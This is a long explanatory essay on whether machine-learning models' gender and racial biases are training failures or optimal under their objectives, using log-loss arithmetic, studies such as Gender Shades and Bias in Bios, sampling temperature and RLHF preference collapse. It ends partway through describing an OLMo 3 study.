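# Should a Trained Model Reproduce a Bias When the Biased Answer Is the Best Solution to Its Training Objective?

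## Two ways a trained model can be biased

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People call a model biased when its outputs treat or depict groups of people differently in a way they object to. For example, a face-analysis system may fail more often on dark skin, and a text generator may describe nearly every nurse as a woman. The face-analysis system falls short of what its developers trained it to do, while the text generator may be doing what it was trained to do almost perfectly, because most of the nurses in its training text were women. Better training would fix the face-analysis system's bias but leave the text generator's in place, and might even strengthen it.

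### What training optimises

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve a score called the objective. The objective can be a loss, which measures how badly predictions fit the data and which training tries to lower. It can also be a reward, such as the rating that human judges give to an answer, which training tries to raise. The optimum is the predictor with the lowest expected loss, or the highest expected reward, for a given objective, data distribution and set of inputs. "Expected" means averaged over the training distribution, which is the probabilities with which examples occur in the data a model learns from. Real models approach the optimum without reaching it, because examples and parameters are limited and the search for good parameter values is imperfect.

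A language model's basic training objective is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe this as minimising prediction loss on large collections of text, typically from the internet. They also point out that predicting human-written text differs from most of the tasks people give a model, so the objective can actively encourage bad performance on those tasks. A model trained only this way is called a base model. Developers of chat assistants then change the objective through post-training, which uses examples, human preferences or other rewards.

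"Bias" has a statistical sense and a social one. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is biased in this sense, even if no one is treated unjustly. The social sense implies a moral complaint, and it can apply even when no estimate is wrong. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes Toronto-area school boards that assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. Teachers were in short supply, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons, even though the sorting contained no error.

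Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, apply this contrast to data. They define statistical bias as a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. For instance, a lender that learns only from people who received loans has no record of how rejected applicants would have repaid. Societal bias can remain even when the sample is representative and accurate, because the data may still reflect social structures that people have reason to object to. In their example, arrest records measure crime badly, and worse for some groups than for others. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a perfect measurement of crime would remove the statistical bias but not the normative bias, since crime rates reflect societal bias, including in how a society defines crime.

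Both of those are properties of data. A trained model's biases also differ in how they relate to its objective. A *bias the objective penalises* is a group-related error that raises the loss or lowers the reward, so better training would remove it. A *bias at the optimum* is a group-related pattern that the best predictor also shows. Removing it raises the loss or requires a different objective, data set or set of inputs.

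### Faces and nurses

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) documents the best-known example of a bias the objective penalises. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one existing test set and 86.2 per cent of another, so they assembled a more even one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist graded the skin types. In the spring of 2017, the systems misclassified between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Picture quality did not fully explain the gap. On the South African portraits, which had the most consistent pose and lighting, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

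Each of those errors would raise any ordinary training loss, because the portrait has a right label and the system gave the wrong one. The companies did not disclose their training data, so the reason the errors persisted has to be inferred. The usual explanation is that the data included few darker-skinned women, which would weaken the penalty for getting them wrong. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 per cent of one of the older test sets. If they had the same share of the training data, failing on a third of them would add only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate, so fixing those failures would reduce the loss only slightly. The World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* quotes Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, on a newer model with much more even accuracy. IBM had used half a million images with "balanced types" and also a different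 neural network, so we cannot tell from its account how much the data alone contributed.

The nurse example comes from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which mainly studied GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Vig and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured the probabilities of the next word. In their worked example, "she" gets about 22.4 per cent and "he" about 3.1 per cent. When "man" replaces "nurse", the figures become 2.4 and 31.5. They count a model as perfectly unbiased when the two pronouns are equally likely after an occupation, but the training loss contains no standard for how pronouns ought to be distributed. The prompt doesn't specify the nurse's gender, so there is no correct label for the model to miss. The loss instead penalises the model for departing from the proportion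 of pronouns in the training text.

### Why the loss favours the skew

Suppose that after some occupation 90 per cent of the pronouns in the training text are female and the rest male. A model that sees only the occupation has to give one probability, q, to "she" and the remainder, 1 − q, to "he". Log loss, the standard loss for text, charges the negative logarithm of whatever probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The charge is −ln q when that word is "she" and −ln(1 − q) when it is "he", in units called nats. Averaged over the text, the expected loss is

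L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q).

At the minimum the slope is zero:

dL/dq = −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q) = 0.

Multiplying through by q(1 − q) gives 0.9(1 − q) = 0.1q, so q = 0.9. The second derivative, 0.9/q² + 0.1/(1 − q)², is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so this is the only minimum. The same steps give q = p for any share p of female pronouns.

| Probability given to "she" | Loss when the word is "she" | Loss when the word is "he" | Expected loss |
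|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.470 |

Equal shares cost more than twice as much as the matching prediction. Exaggeration costs too. A model that gives "she" 0.99 saves a little on the many female pronouns and then pays 4.605 nats each time a "he" turns up. Log loss therefore favours the stereotype only up to its frequency in the data. The overconfident model has two biases at once: a skew of 0.90 that sits at the optimum, and nine extra points that the objective penalises. Researchers call the excess bias amplification. (Other losses and rewards can put the optimum somewhere else.)

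For classifiers, which output a label instead of a probability, *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) states that a model with no prediction errors has exactly the same discrimination as its training data.

### A test, and some evidence for it

A practical test is whether more data, a larger model or better optimisation would remove the bias while the objective, inputs and training distribution stay fixed. If they would, the objective penalises the bias. If the model would instead settle at the proportion in the data, the bias is part of the best solution to the objective.

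Adding photographs of darker-skinned women changes the training distribution but not the optimum, as long as each photograph shows enough to determine the label. A classifier that labels every face correctly has the lowest loss under both the old mix and the new one, so rebalancing only helps the model reach that optimum. Rebalancing the nurse sentences to equal shares, however, moves the optimum from 0.90 to 0.50.

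*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) made the same distinction for falsehoods. When OpenAI's GPT-3 was given 1241 × 123, it answered 14812, but the product is 152,643. It had learned multiplication badly, and its training objective did not encourage that answer. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck, which is a likely continuation because people often write it. Lin and colleagues called answers like the mirror one imitative falsehoods. They expected larger models to make fewer errors like the multiplication one and produce more imitative falsehoods. On their 817 questions, the largest models then available were generally the least truthful, and in one family the largest was 17 per cent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same syntax but no popular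 misconception behind them, so odd phrasing probably did not cause the result.

Gaps in error rates between groups have a more exact treatment. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, prove that a model's expected error on a group a splits into parts:

error(a) = N(a) + B(a) + V(a).

N, for noise, is the error that remains for the best possible predictor with the inputs at hand. B is bias in the statistician's sense, the error that comes from a model too rigid to fit the group. V, for variance, is the error that comes from learning from one particular finite sample. A more flexible model lowers B and more examples lower V, but neither changes N. If N differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error on both unless it gets new information or departs from the best available predictions.

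So a gap in accuracy is not always a failure to learn. Buolamwini and Gebru mention that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. If a photograph has lost the detail a classifier needs, a larger network cannot recover it, and a better photograph is needed. Chen and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the gap that would remain with unlimited data. As the number of training examples n grows, a group's error tends to follow the curve αn^(−β) + δ. When a separate curve is fitted to each group, the difference between the two values of δ estimates the remaining gap, though they warn that δ is often hard to estimate from samples of practical size.

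Model size gives a rougher check. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, a model that fills in blanked-out words, at four sizes from 11 to 110 million parameters. When trained on Wikipedia, larger versions showed stronger gender stereotyping of occupations. After further training to detect toxic comments, larger versions showed smaller gaps between groups in how often they flagged harmless sentences. This pattern would be expected if the text loss favours the pronoun skew while the classification loss penalises false alarms. However, models of every size linked words such as "gay" with toxicity, and this link did not shrink in the larger ones. Ali and colleagues think it probably came from the data used in the further training.

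*Scaling Language Models* (2021), on DeepMind's Gopher models, fits less neatly. It reports no consistent correlation between a model's size and its gender-occupation bias across different prompts and gender terms. But the arithmetic implies that training pulls a model toward the proportion in its data, which is not quite the same as making bigger models more biased. A small model may start on either side of that proportion, or may already be close to it, in which case extra size can change little.

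### A sentence that grammar settles, and one it leaves open

The two kinds of bias can occur in the same task, and even with the same words. Suppose a system has to identify whom "she" refers to in "The surgeon phoned the nurse, didn't she?" and "The surgeon phoned the nurse before she went home". The first is a tag question, so English grammar requires "she" to refer to the subject, the surgeon. A system that answers "the nurse" because nurses are mostly women has made a mistake. The mistake increases its loss, and a more capable system should make it less often.

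In the other sentence, either person could be going home. If the writers of such sentences meant the nurse eight times in ten, the best predictor gives the nurse a probability of 0.8, and it may well compute that probability partly from which occupation is mostly female. Relying on the stereotype lowers the expected loss here, although it raises the expected loss in the tag question.

*BBQ* (2021), a widely used set of test questions about stereotypes, has a similar design. Each question appears once with too little context to answer it and once with enough. One asks whether a grandson or a grandfather, who were trying to book a cab, was uncomfortable using the phone. *BBQ* reports that models showed much stronger bias when the context was insufficient. With enough context, they were still up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer agreed with a social bias than when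 it conflicted with one, and that gap is plain error. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which adapts the test to Spanish and Catalan, reports that when the context was insufficient, the 9-billion-parameter base version of EuroLLM was less accurate and more biased than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

Using BBQ as evidence is complicated because it counts "unknown" as the correct answer whenever the context gives too little information to answer the question. It therefore always scores a stereotyped guess in those cases as wrong, even though the loss for predicting text can favour that guess. A developer who trained a model on BBQ's labels would penalise the guess, so whether a biased answer is optimal depends on the training objective.

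### An optimum is relative

The objective, the data and the inputs can each change which solution is best. The BBQ labels show the effect of the objective. A dispute from 2020, recounted by Stinson, shows the effect of the data. A tool for sharpening blurry photographs had turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that the training photographs were mainly of white people, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. A blurred picture is generally compatible with many faces, so preferring the kind most common in the training set can be the best solution to the objective. Face systems can therefore have biases at the optimum too, and a different data set would change those biases.

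A model that fits its training data optimally can reproduce both kinds of data bias that Mitchell and colleagues distinguish, statistical and societal. Suppose women hold 80 per cent of the posts in an occupation, but writers use female pronouns for it 90 per cent of the time. A model that fits this text optimally gives "she" a probability of 0.90. Ten percentage points of the skew are statistical bias, a mismatch between the text and the workforce that a more representative sample would correct. The rest accurately reflects the workforce, and the question of societal bias is whether it is also objectionable.

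Inputs matter because 0.90 is an average over everything the model cannot see. If an earlier sentence has introduced the nurse as Mr Okafor, the best prediction for "she" drops close to zero. If the passage always establishes the person's gender, the occupation no longer affects the best prediction, and the lowest achievable loss on the pronoun falls from 0.325 to zero.

AI alignment researchers, who try to make systems do what their designers intend, similarly distinguish a wrong objective from a failure to learn the right one. They often call these outer and inner misalignment. An unwanted bias at the optimum roughly corresponds to outer misalignment, and the misread faces to inner misalignment. The match is loose, partly because some writers judge outer alignment by the objective alone while others include the training data. "Inner misalignment" also had a narrower original meaning, a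 trained system that pursues a goal of its own, and a classifier that mislabels a portrait isn't doing that.

People who study bias have not settled on a vocabulary either. McKenzie and colleagues classify social bias as "unwanted imitation". *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) calls poor performance for some groups quality-of-service harm and traces it to selection bias in the training data. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses both absorbed prejudice and worse performance for marginalised users as societal biases in AI systems. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare define bias technically, as the gap between the best possible model and the best one that a given learning method can reach. By that definition, a model at the optimum has no bias, even if it writes stereotypes about nurses.

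Renaming the skew does not settle what to do about it. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found that different instructions could steer a large model toward pronouns that track US employment statistics or toward pronouns unrelated to them. They wrote that it was "not clear" which was more appropriate. Nobody doubts which output is right for the face system, but for the nurse somebody has to decide whether the model should write "she" as often as its training text does, in proportion to the share of nurses who are women, half the time, or not at all until it knows who the nurse is.

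## How the loss, the sampling method and the reward move the optimum

When 90 per cent of the pronouns that follow an occupation are female, a model minimises log loss by giving "she" a probability of 0.90. That figure depends on the loss and on the model being free to answer with a probability, but many systems have to give a single answer. Developers also use sampling methods that change a language model's probabilities, and they train chat assistants further on rewards. With the same training text, these choices can keep the skew at 90 per cent, raise it to 100 per cent or remove it.

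### Naming one answer

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The matching loss, called zero-one loss, charges 1 for a wrong answer and nothing for a right one. Suppose a model sees only the occupation and answers "she" in a share s of cases. Its expected accuracy is

0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s.

Accuracy rises linearly with s, so the best choice is s = 1. A model that always answers "she" is right 90 per cent of the time, while one that copies the data by answering "she" in a random nine cases out of ten is right only 82 per cent of the time. The best strategy is the same for any female majority, so even at 51 per cent the most accurate model answers "she" every time.

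So bias amplification can be the best solution to some objectives, but never to log loss. It happens because the model is uncertain. If a classifier could identify the right answer in every case, defaulting to the majority answer would not improve its score.

### When the evidence is weak

Most classifiers have some evidence about each case but not enough to be sure. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how far the best classifier exaggerates in that situation. Each case has a label y, either 1 or 0, and a share p* of cases have the label 1, which is the majority. The classifier h looks at some measurements x and answers 1 or 0. They define its bias amplification as

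B = E[h(x) − y],

which is how often the classifier answers 1, minus how often 1 is true. The definition does not mention social groups. It measures a social bias only when the label is itself a group, as when a system names the gender of a person in a photograph.

They assume that the measurements within each class are independent and follow bell curves, with the same spread in both classes but different averages. D is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. When D is 0, the measurements give no information about the class, and when D is large, they almost determine it.

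The best classifier then adds two numbers. One is the evidence, the logarithm of how much likelier the measurements are in class 1 than in class 0. The other is the logarithm of the prior odds, ln(p*/(1 − p*)). The classifier answers 1 if the sum is positive. Among true 1s the evidence averages D²/2, among true 0s it averages −D²/2, and in both classes its standard deviation is D. Write c for −ln(p*/(1 − p*))/D, and Φ(z) for the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The classifier answers 0 with probability Φ(c + D/2) when the truth is 0, and with probability Φ(c − D/2) when the truth is 1. Weighting these by the size of each class gives their Proposition 1:

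B = 1 − p* − (1 − p*)Φ(c + D/2) − p*Φ(c − D/2).

If the classes are the same size, c is zero, the terms cancel and B is zero at every distance. Now take a majority of 3/4 and averages half a standard deviation apart. Since ln 3 is about 1.10, c is about −2.20. The classifier answers 0 for only 2.6 per cent of true 0s and 0.7 per cent of true 1s, so it names the majority about 99 per cent of the time. The formula gives these figures for a majority of 75 per cent:

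| Distance between averages (standard deviations) | How often the best classifier names the majority | Accuracy | Minority cases it recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 75.1% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 77.7% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 87.3% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 94.5% | 87.2% |

In the top row, the classifier makes almost no use of the measurements. It is right 75.1 per cent of the time, and would be right 75 per cent of the time if it ignored them. Any other rule would be less accurate, so training the same classifier better can't remove this amplification, though better measurements would remove most of it.

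Leino and colleagues found roughly the predicted pattern when they fitted this kind of classifier to four public data sets. On drug-consumption records, with a 78 per cent majority and class averages 0.86 standard deviations apart, it overpredicted the majority by 12 percentage points. On breast-cancer records, with a 63 per cent majority and class averages 1.81 standard deviations apart, it overpredicted the majority by 2 points. Real data only approximate the assumptions, though. The classifier was right 75.6 per cent of the time on the drug data, less than the 78 per cent it would have scored by always naming the majority, so it was not the best classifier there.

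### When training overweights weak features

Leino and colleagues also identified a kind of amplification that better training removes. Logistic regression, a common classifier, multiplies each feature of a case by a weight and adds the results. Developers often fit the weights by stochastic gradient descent, which lowers the loss in many small steps, each based on a few examples.

An experiment designed to isolate the effect of training used artificial data with two equal classes, for which the best classifier would not amplify any bias. Each class had one strong feature pointing to it, and many weak, noisy features all pointed to class 1. When examples were scarce, gradient descent gave the weak features more weight than the best classifier gives them. These small errors all favored class 1, so the classifier predicted it too often. The effect faded as the training set grew. It also depended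 on the fitting method. A support vector machine, another type of classifier, showed the same skew when fitted by stochastic gradient descent but little skew when fitted by a different algorithm.

Their most effective remedy keeps only the features with the strongest influence on the output, using the cut-off that gives the least skew without lowering accuracy on the training data. On the prostate data set, the skew fell from 47.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while accuracy on new cases rose from 52.7 to 90.2 per cent. On a deep network that labels celebrity photographs as attractive or not, the skew fell from 7.7 to 0.2 points and accuracy rose from 79.6 to 79.9 per cent. Of the ten data sets, accuracy dropped by a point on one, and the skew did not fall at all on another.

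In one of their comparisons, the two kinds of amplification worked in opposite directions. On a data set called colon, they tried a standard technique that shrinks weights towards zero. Accuracy rose from 58.5 to 64.5 per cent, but the skew also rose, from 23.1 points to 35.5. The majority class made up 64.5 per cent of the data set, so a classifier that always predicts the majority would have the same accuracy and skew as the second classifier.

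Model size is an unreliable guide to which kind of amplification is present. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created two artificial groups of images by inverting some of them, and controlled how strongly group correlated with label. Every image had a correct label, so a perfect classifier would have amplified nothing. The smallest networks amplified most, perhaps because inversion was easier to recognise than the objects. As the networks became deeper or wider, amplification fell, then rose again past a certain size even though accuracy on new images kept improving. The best value of a setting that limits the size of the weights was also different for accuracy than for reducing amplification, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone may keep some amplification that the loss does not require.

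### Cooks and surgeons

In the best-known measurement of amplification, *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33 per cent of the training pictures of cooking, but the model named a man as the cook in only 16 per cent of new ones. Men did 87.8 per cent of the tuning in the training pictures and all of it in the model's predictions. Across 212 activities, the gender skew grew by 5 percentage points on average, and by 7.2 points for activities that were already at least 70 per cent one gender.

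The model learned probabilities but output only the highest-scoring description of each picture. When a picture leaves the cook's gender unclear, this step favours women for the reason in Proposition 1. Zhao and colleagues adjusted scores across the whole test set to bring the gender ratio in the outputs for each activity closer to its ratio in training. Average amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025, while the share of correctly labelled roles fell only slightly, from 24.14 to 24.01 per cent.

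That tiny loss of accuracy does not prove that the amplification was a training failure, because removing amplification at the optimum can reduce accuracy almost as little. In the row of the table above where the averages are two standard deviations apart, moving the classifier's cut-off until it predicts the majority exactly 75 per cent of the time lowers accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point, because the answers that change are the least certain ones. When the averages are half a standard deviation apart, the classifier is barely more accurate than always predicting the majority, yet matching the data would produce many more wrong answers.

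A model's probabilities give a better test than its top answers, because log loss penalises any exaggeration in them. In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) found amplification in the probabilities as well as in the top answers, and removed nearly all of it with little loss of performance. At least part of the exaggeration was therefore avoidable.

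The same questions arise when a model uses gender to predict occupation. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations, removed the sentence that stated the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest. Women made up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test set. The simplest classifier, which uses only the presence or absence of each word, recognised 71 per cent of the male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of the female ones, so women were only 11.6 per cent of the surgeons it correctly identified. Across occupations, the rarer women were, the worse the classifier did at recognising them compared with men.

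An accurate classifier would do some of this. Suppose half of all physicians are women, and a biography fits a surgeon and a physician equally well apart from its pronouns. "He" multiplies the odds of surgeon by 0.854/0.5, or about 1.7, and "she" multiplies them by 0.146/0.5, or about 0.3. If the classifier must name one occupation, it calls every such man a surgeon and every such woman a physician, even though the pronoun only shifted the odds.

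When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", the gaps narrowed but did not close, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. Those words evidently added little that the rest of the biography did not already supply. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74 for the word-based classifier, and a separate classifier could still guess the person's gender from the edited text 65.5 per cent of the time, where chance was 50 per cent.

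### Measuring the exaggeration

The size of the amplification in the photograph study depends heavily on how one measures it. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released for a second data set, in which a model named both the objects in a picture and the gender of the person. The model had labelled 75.6 per cent of the pictures as showing a man, while the true figure was 71.2 per cent. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off for "man" so that the two rates matched, average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The more elaborate correction by Zhao and colleagues had lowered it to 0.021. Most of the measured effect on this data set therefore came from a general tendency to predict "man", not from links between gender and particular objects. An optimal classifier with imperfect evidence would also overpredict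 a 71 per cent majority, so the result does not settle whether the tendency was an error.

They also showed that the original measure can get the direction of a stereotype wrong. Men appear in 56 per cent of the pictures with ovens, so the measure counts ovens as associated with men. But the data set has about two and a half times as many men as women, so ovens appear with women more often than chance would predict. When the trained model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

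A single score can also hide where the exaggeration comes from. Keyboards appeared with men 70 per cent of the time in training and 83 per cent of the time in the predictions. The increase arose because the model used keyboards as evidence that a person was a man. In the other direction, it predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men. Wang and Russakovsky proposed separate scores for the two directions. When they masked the people in the pictures, the score for predicting gender from objects rose from 0.027 to 0.049, which is consistent with the idea that a model relies more on correlations in its training data when the evidence is weaker.

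Later papers found further problems with these measures. *DPA* (2024) points out that when the data set was balanced, no earlier measure could tell whether bias in a given direction had increased or decreased. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) shows that a few rare cases can greatly change the scores for combinations of attributes, and that these scores can reflect a difference between the training and test sets rather than something the model did. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) argues that one existing measure cannot separate an image-captioning model's bias from bias already in the pictures.

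Open-ended text poses a more basic difficulty, because whether a model is "more skewed than the data" depends on which data is chosen for the comparison. Wang and Russakovsky filled in blanks with a version of BERT and scored its links from occupations to pronouns, using the same outputs against several baselines. Amplification was 0.137 against equal shares for "he" and "she", and 0.037 against counts from English Wikipedia. Against US labour statistics it was −0.125, meaning that on average the model was less skewed than the workforce.

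### Sampling at a temperature

A language model that gives "she" a probability of 0.90 will write "she" 90 per cent of the time only if the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Most software has a setting called temperature, T. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities are squared:

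0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.988.

The odds go from 9:1 to 81:1, and the model now writes "she" about 98.8 per cent of the time. As T approaches zero, it writes "she" every time, which also maximises accuracy. Other common settings discard unlikely tokens. Top-p, for example, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, and with a total of 0.9 it would drop "he" here. These settings change the output without any training, so a model that matches its training text perfectly can still give a user an exaggerated stereotype.

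Raising the temperature has the opposite effect, but it is a poor remedy. At T = 2 the odds are 3:1, and no finite temperature makes the two pronouns equally likely. A higher temperature also brings the odds closer to even in every other choice the model makes, including choices between text that makes sense and text that doesn't. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a chat model for short stories about a doctor. At a temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more but began to fill with strings that were not words.

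### Rewards and the pull of the base model

In post-training, developers often fit the reward to the choices of human raters. To stop the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Call the starting model's probability for an answer π₀(y), the new model's probability π(y) and the reward r(y). Training tries to maximise

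Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best model follows from one observation. If the objective rose faster with the probability of one answer than with the probability of another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would improve it. So at the maximum, the slope must be the same for every answer:

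r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β = constant.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that this maximum is unique and that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. For two pronouns, Z cancels:

odds of "she" to "he" = starting odds × exp((r(she) − r(he))/β).

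Suppose the reward does not depend on gender. It might score helpfulness and grammar, and give a story the same score whichever pronoun the nurse gets. The exponential is then 1, and the odds stay at 9:1. The best solution to the new objective therefore keeps the skew learned from predicting text, and more reward training of the same kind will not remove it.

To produce equal shares, the reward must favour the rarer pronoun. The exponential has to cancel a factor of 9, so the reward for "he" must be β ln 9, or about 2.20β, higher than the reward for "she". The required gap differs between occupations. It is only 0.41β for an occupation with 60 per cent female pronouns but 4.60β for one with 99 per cent, so a fixed bonus for the rarer pronoun would overcorrect some occupations and undercorrect others.

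These gaps are small in practice. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Under the standard model of rater choices, called Bradley–Terry, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards, so a reward gap corresponds to a percentage of raters. Starting from 90 per cent "she" and taking β as 0.1:

| Extra reward for "she" | Raters who prefer the "she" version | Share of "she" in the best model |
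|---|---|---|
| −4.39β | 39% | 10% |
| −2.20β | 45% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 2.20β | 55% | 98.8% |
| 4.39β | 61% | 99.9% |

A 55 per cent preference among raters has the same effect on the pronouns as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. In a more extreme example from Slocum and colleagues, the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and 80 per cent of raters prefer one of them. With β at 0.1, the best model gives the preferred answer 99.9999 per cent of the time.

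### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), misrepresents raters even when the reward captures their preferences exactly. They focus on β = 1, where the starting model has much more influence. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer "he" in some sentence and the starting odds are 9:1 for "she". The best model's odds are 9 × 40/60, or 6:1, so it writes "she" 86 per cent of the time although most raters preferred "he". If the starting model gives an answer almost no probability, the trained model will too, whatever the raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

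They looked for the conditions that produce it in two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two answers and compared how strongly the starting model and the reward model preferred one over the other. The starting model's preferences were often close to 100 to 0, while the reward model's were much more even. They suspect that length explains much of this, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts, which makes a long answer far less likely than a short one. Two sentences that differ by one pronoun have the same length, so the finding does not carry over directly to the nurse example.

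Their alternative drops the comparison with the starting model and rewards variety instead, so that the best model gives each answer the share that raters' preferences imply. The unrestricted version produced unnatural text, so they had to limit it to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability. The restricted version cut the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 per cent on Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent on OPT-1.3B.

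Researchers disagree about the cause of the problem. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues trace it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as limiting the collapse. The formula for the best model supports each side on a different point. The penalty introduces the factor π₀(y), which carries over the starting model's skew. The reward tends to turn a modest majority into near-unanimity, and this effect grows as β shrinks. With no penalty, the objective is average reward, which is linear in the probabilities, as accuracy is. Xiao and colleagues show that a 51 per cent majority among raters would then make the best model give the majority's answer every time.

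If there is no KL penalty and the reward is the same for both pronouns, every split between them is equally good, so the outcome depends on the training process. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, studied this for problems with several equally rewarded correct answers. The model learns from its own samples, so an answer it already gives more often gets reinforced more often. They prove that the gap between two correct answers is expected to widen at each step, at a rate proportional to the difference in their probabilities. In a small simulation with three correct answers, almost all the probability ended up on the one that had started ahead. Their larger experiments concerned mathematics, but the argument does not depend on the subject, so a model that starts at 9:1 would tend to drift towards "she" without anyone rewarding the drift. A KL penalty need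 not prevent this during real training, since *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar advantage for already likely answers with the penalty in place.

Adjusting the sampling temperature afterwards may not restore variety lost in training, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that it cannot. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that chat models could state what a distribution of answers should look like and still fail to reproduce it over repeated calls. It traces this failure to post-training.

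*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers, without any reward, can leave outputs either less varied or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data. It also describes evidence that raters tend to favour answers to which a base model already gives high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, and adds that collecting more preferences does not remove this tendency. Even a slight preference for the familiar pronoun would have an effect. With β at 0.1, a 55 per cent preference for "she" would raise the model's use of "she" for the nurse from 90 per cent to 98.8 per cent.

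## What models do with gender and occupation

The arithmetic so far has compared a model with its training text, but many published measurements compare a model with the workforce, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. Each occupation has a share of women in the training text, a share among the characters a model writes about, and a share in labour statistics. Log loss pushes a base model only towards the share in the training text. A model that matches the workforce may therefore do so because the text differs from the workforce and the model differs from the text by the same amount in the opposite direction.

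### One model at four stages of training

The most detailed evidence comes from OLMo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers released the training data and a copy of the model saved after each stage of training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested four of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters. The first was the base model. The other three were saved after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation on ranked pairs of answers, and a final stage that rewarded the model on tasks where a program can check the answer.

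They asked each copy for short life stories of workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education, at four sampling temperatures. Half of the 19,200 prompts stated the worker's gender, and half left it open. A separate language model then labelled the worker in each story as male, female or unstated. When the prompt had stated a gender, the label matched it 90.5 per cent of the time and was the opposite gender 5.5 per cent of the time.

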